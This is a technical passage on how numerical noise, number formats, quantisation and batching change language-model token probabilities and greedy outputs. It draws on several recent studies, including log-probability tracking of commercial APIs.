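Numerical noise can change a model's probabilities without changing the text. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these changes by running each test question 50 times in batches of 2 to 16 with other, randomly chosen questions. They tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, all in bfloat16. They compared runs only up to the first token at which any run diverged, so that every comparison had the same preceding text.

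Probabilities in the middle of the range varied noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The logits varied by about the same amount at every probability, so the difference must come from softmax. As derived earlier, at τ = 1 a small change in the gap between two logits changes a probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that amount. The table shows the effect of a 0.05 change in the gap.

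| Probability before the change | Shift in probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 points |
| 80% | 0.80 points |
| 90% | 0.45 points |
| 99% | 0.05 points |
| 99.9% | 0.005 points |

According to the abstract, the effect is significant and roughly constant between 0.1 and 0.9, while the results section gives the range as 0.2 to 0.8. The formula predicts that the effect declines gradually on both sides of 0.5, with no sharp boundary at the ends of either range.

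Most probabilities are too close to 0 or 1 to move much. Among the ten most probable tokens at each position, about 90% had probabilities that varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and about 1% had probabilities that varied by at least 5 points. For a token near 50%, a range of 5 points corresponds to a range of about 0.2 in the logit gap. The range of 50 normally distributed values is typically 4.5 standard deviations, so a range of 0.2 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The variation was similar across models, including four sizes of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, but it increased with batch size.

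Fu and colleagues conclude that numerical noise will also have a non-negligible effect on text sampled above temperature zero. This is true of individual runs but less so of long-run behaviour, because if the noise raises a probability of 50% as often as it lowers it, sampling still picks that token about half the time. The effect is easier to see when a developer fixes the random seed to make sampled runs repeatable. With two possible tokens, a shift of 1.25 percentage points changes the token only if the random number falls between the old and new probabilities, which happens 1.25% of the time. Under greedy choice, the same noise can decide the token every time there is an exact tie.

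### The probability of a flip

A simple model predicts how often noise changes a greedy choice. Let $g$ be the logit gap between the top two tokens without noise, and let the noise in that gap be normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The runner-up wins when the noise outweighs the gap, which has probability

$$f = \Phi(-g/s),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The table assumes $s$ = 0.05 and compares this with ordinary sampling between the same two tokens.

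| Logit gap | Greedy choice picks the runner-up | Sampling at τ = 1 picks the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 48.8% |
| 0.10 | 2.3% | 47.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.13% | 46.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.003% | 45.0% |

A sampler splits almost evenly between two options with a gap of 0.2, but a greedy system with this much noise almost always makes the same choice. In the Feynman experiment, the minority choice appeared 8 times in 1,000, which suggests a gap of about 2.4 times the noise.

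*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, states that the variation left at temperature 0 is limited to the few items where a model is nearly torn between two options. That is reasonable for one-word answers, but a long answer gives the model many chances to meet a near tie. If two runs have a 1% chance of choosing differently at each of 100 independent decisions, the chance that they diverge somewhere is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. (The 1% here is a chance of disagreement between two runs. If each run has a probability $f$ of departing from the noise-free choice, two independent runs disagree with probability 2$f$(1 − $f$), which is nearly twice as high when $f$ is small.)

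Gaps vary from token to token, so the flip rate has to be averaged over them. Suppose 10% of positions have a gap below 0.5, spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and that $s$ is 0.04. Noise then flips about 0.4 × 0.04/0.5, or 3.2%, of those positions, by the same calculation as for policy churn. That is 0.32% of all tokens, which makes the chance of at least one flip in 256 tokens 56%. A developer can estimate this chance for a particular answer by recording the gaps from one run and combining their flip probabilities, much as Fu and colleagues suggest. Measuring $s$ still requires some repeated runs.

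Comparisons between servers support the view that noise is present throughout but flips the choice of token where the gap between the top options is small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Runs diverged where the most probable token changed, and in reasoning models the top two tokens were often extremely close in probability. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that different inference engines gave slightly different log-probabilities even while their greedy choices still matched. Reasoning models showed more of this drift.

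However, the normal curve is only an approximation. The workload determines the noise from batching, so two runs under identical conditions have the same noise and don't diverge. Bfloat16 also turns smooth changes in the gap into jumps of a fixed size, and an exact tie can remain after small disturbances. The tie-breaking rule then gives the same token each time.

### Different number formats

The clearest measurements of flips come from comparing two number formats. Du, Khan and colleagues ran the same models with greedy choice in bfloat16 and float16 in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026). In their controlled set-up, repeated runs in one format were bit-for-bit identical, so they could attribute the differences to the format. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats.

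TinyLlama, the smallest model, gave diverging answers on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. The average gap between the top two logits was 0.039 at the points of divergence, compared with 5.7 at the positions measured in answers that agreed. Rounding errors inside the network were about equally large in both groups, so the gap determined whether they changed the output. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two bfloat16 logits were exactly equal. The other 29 must have had an average gap of about 0.08, which is still small.

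Du and colleagues estimate that the two formats typically differ by 0.026 per logit, which changes the gap between two logits by about 0.037. This is close to the 0.04 inferred above from batch effects, though the causes differ. Du and colleagues warn that the errors are neither normal nor independent, so Φ(−$g$/$s$) indicates how small the gap must be for flips to become likely but doesn't give exact rates.

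They also tested a repair that recalculated the model's last layer in float32 whenever the top two logits were less than 0.001 apart. Neither 16-bit format can represent different values that close together above 2, so for logits in that range the threshold picks out exact ties. The repair raised the number of identical TinyLlama answers from 41 to 63 out of 100 and added less than 4% to the running time. Recalculating the last layer at every token produced 60 identical answers and took about 2.5 times as long. The repair no longer helped once the batch size reached eight.

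Different text can still give the same result. On a programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text in bfloat16 and float16 on only 26% of problems, but the programs passed or failed alike on 98%. On mathematics, 9 of 100 problems were correct only in bfloat16 and 10 only in float16. These differences nearly cancelled out, leaving totals of 27 and 28 correct. Llama 3.2 (3B) did better with its normal prompt format, solving 66% of the problems, and only 2% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

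#### Quantisation

*Quantisation* stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory and time but rounds them more coarsely. Du and colleagues tested an 8-bit format, first only in the last layer. When they recalculated that layer wherever the gap was small, using a threshold adjusted to the format, all of TinyLlama's answers matched those of the 16-bit version. This raised agreement by 70 percentage points for TinyLlama and by 56 for Qwen2.5-3B. Because the recalculation was limited to small gaps, TinyLlama's result is good evidence that quantising the last layer changed its choices only when the gap was small.

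When the researchers quantised every linear layer, the repair raised agreement by only 1 point. The last layer now received different inputs in the two versions, so recalculating it precisely couldn't make the results match, even at a near tie. The small gain therefore doesn't show that the flips occurred at large gaps, and the experiment leaves open how flips depend on the gap when the whole model is quantised.

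Under the flip model, coarser rounding should allow larger gaps to reverse. If quantisation disturbs the gap with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.05, a gap of 0.5, or a 62/38 split between two tokens, has a 16% chance of reversing. In a single quantised model, this disturbance is mostly the same on every run. The quantised model may therefore consistently give a different answer from the original model, so repeating the question won't reveal the change.

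### Repeated multiple-choice questions

Tests with one-letter answers avoid the complication of long texts. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) repeated multiple-choice and similar tasks at temperature 0 with a fixed seed and the same infrastructure. Accuracy on 100 college mathematics questions still varied across 20 runs.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers were the same. Their lowest temperature was 0.3, so their results mainly reflect random token sampling. The table shows the share of MMLU-Redux questions on which models were consistent. MMLU-Redux is a general-knowledge test with four options per question.

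| Model | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), before instruction training | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 (8B), instruction-trained | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Overall accuracy barely reflected the inconsistency. At τ = 0.3, the instruction-trained 8B model was inconsistent on about a fifth of the questions, yet its accuracy averaged 64.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points between runs.

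These figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen at temperature 0. If only two options are in contention, a model that picks the leading option 84% of the time has an even chance of passing the nine-out-of-ten test. At τ = 0.3, this requires a logit gap of about 0.5. So for the instruction-trained 8B model, about 21% of questions probably had a gap below 0.5. If those gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, about 2% of all questions have a gap below 0.05, where numerical noise can easily reverse a greedy choice. The same calculation gives about 0.2% for the 70B model.

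### Commercial systems seen from outside

Some commercial models accept a temperature setting but ignore it, so variation in their answers at "temperature 0" can be ordinary sampling. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models ignored the setting when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model also accepts the setting and ignores it.

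Log-probabilities, where a service provides them, show changes too small to alter the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 model endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates for the first token of the response. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, these values fluctuated around an average across identical requests.

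To distinguish lasting changes from such fluctuations, the researchers averaged 24 hourly measurements and compared them with the average of the next 24. If the errors in the measurements are independent, averaging 24 of them cuts the noise by a factor of nearly five. The researchers reported a change only if the two averages differed by more than 1.0 in log-probability, averaged over tokens, and the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might expect the model behind a given name to stay the same.

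None of the suspected changes was at OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that nothing changed there. A difference of 1.0 in log-probability means a token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. A smaller shift of 0.4 in a logit gap could turn a 55/45 preference into a 45/55 one and reverse a greedy choice without triggering an alert. Chauvin and colleagues could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning in laboratory tests with a more sensitive statistical procedure.

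Even clear evidence of a change doesn't show what caused it. The provider might have updated the model, quantised it, changed its hidden instructions or moved it to different processors. The researchers asked four providers about suspected changes. Two didn't reply. The other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

Hardware and software also leave consistent traces in the output. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) identified the inference engine, the attention software and the processor type from text generated at temperature 0, with 100% accuracy in tests on three models. At temperature 0.3, average accuracy fell to 71–80%, depending on the component. If a provider routes requests between two kinds of server, a user may therefore see two recurring answers to the same prompt. Two versions of the model could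 produce the same pattern. Only the provider can distinguish the two cases, by replaying the prompt with the same weights, hardware and batch.
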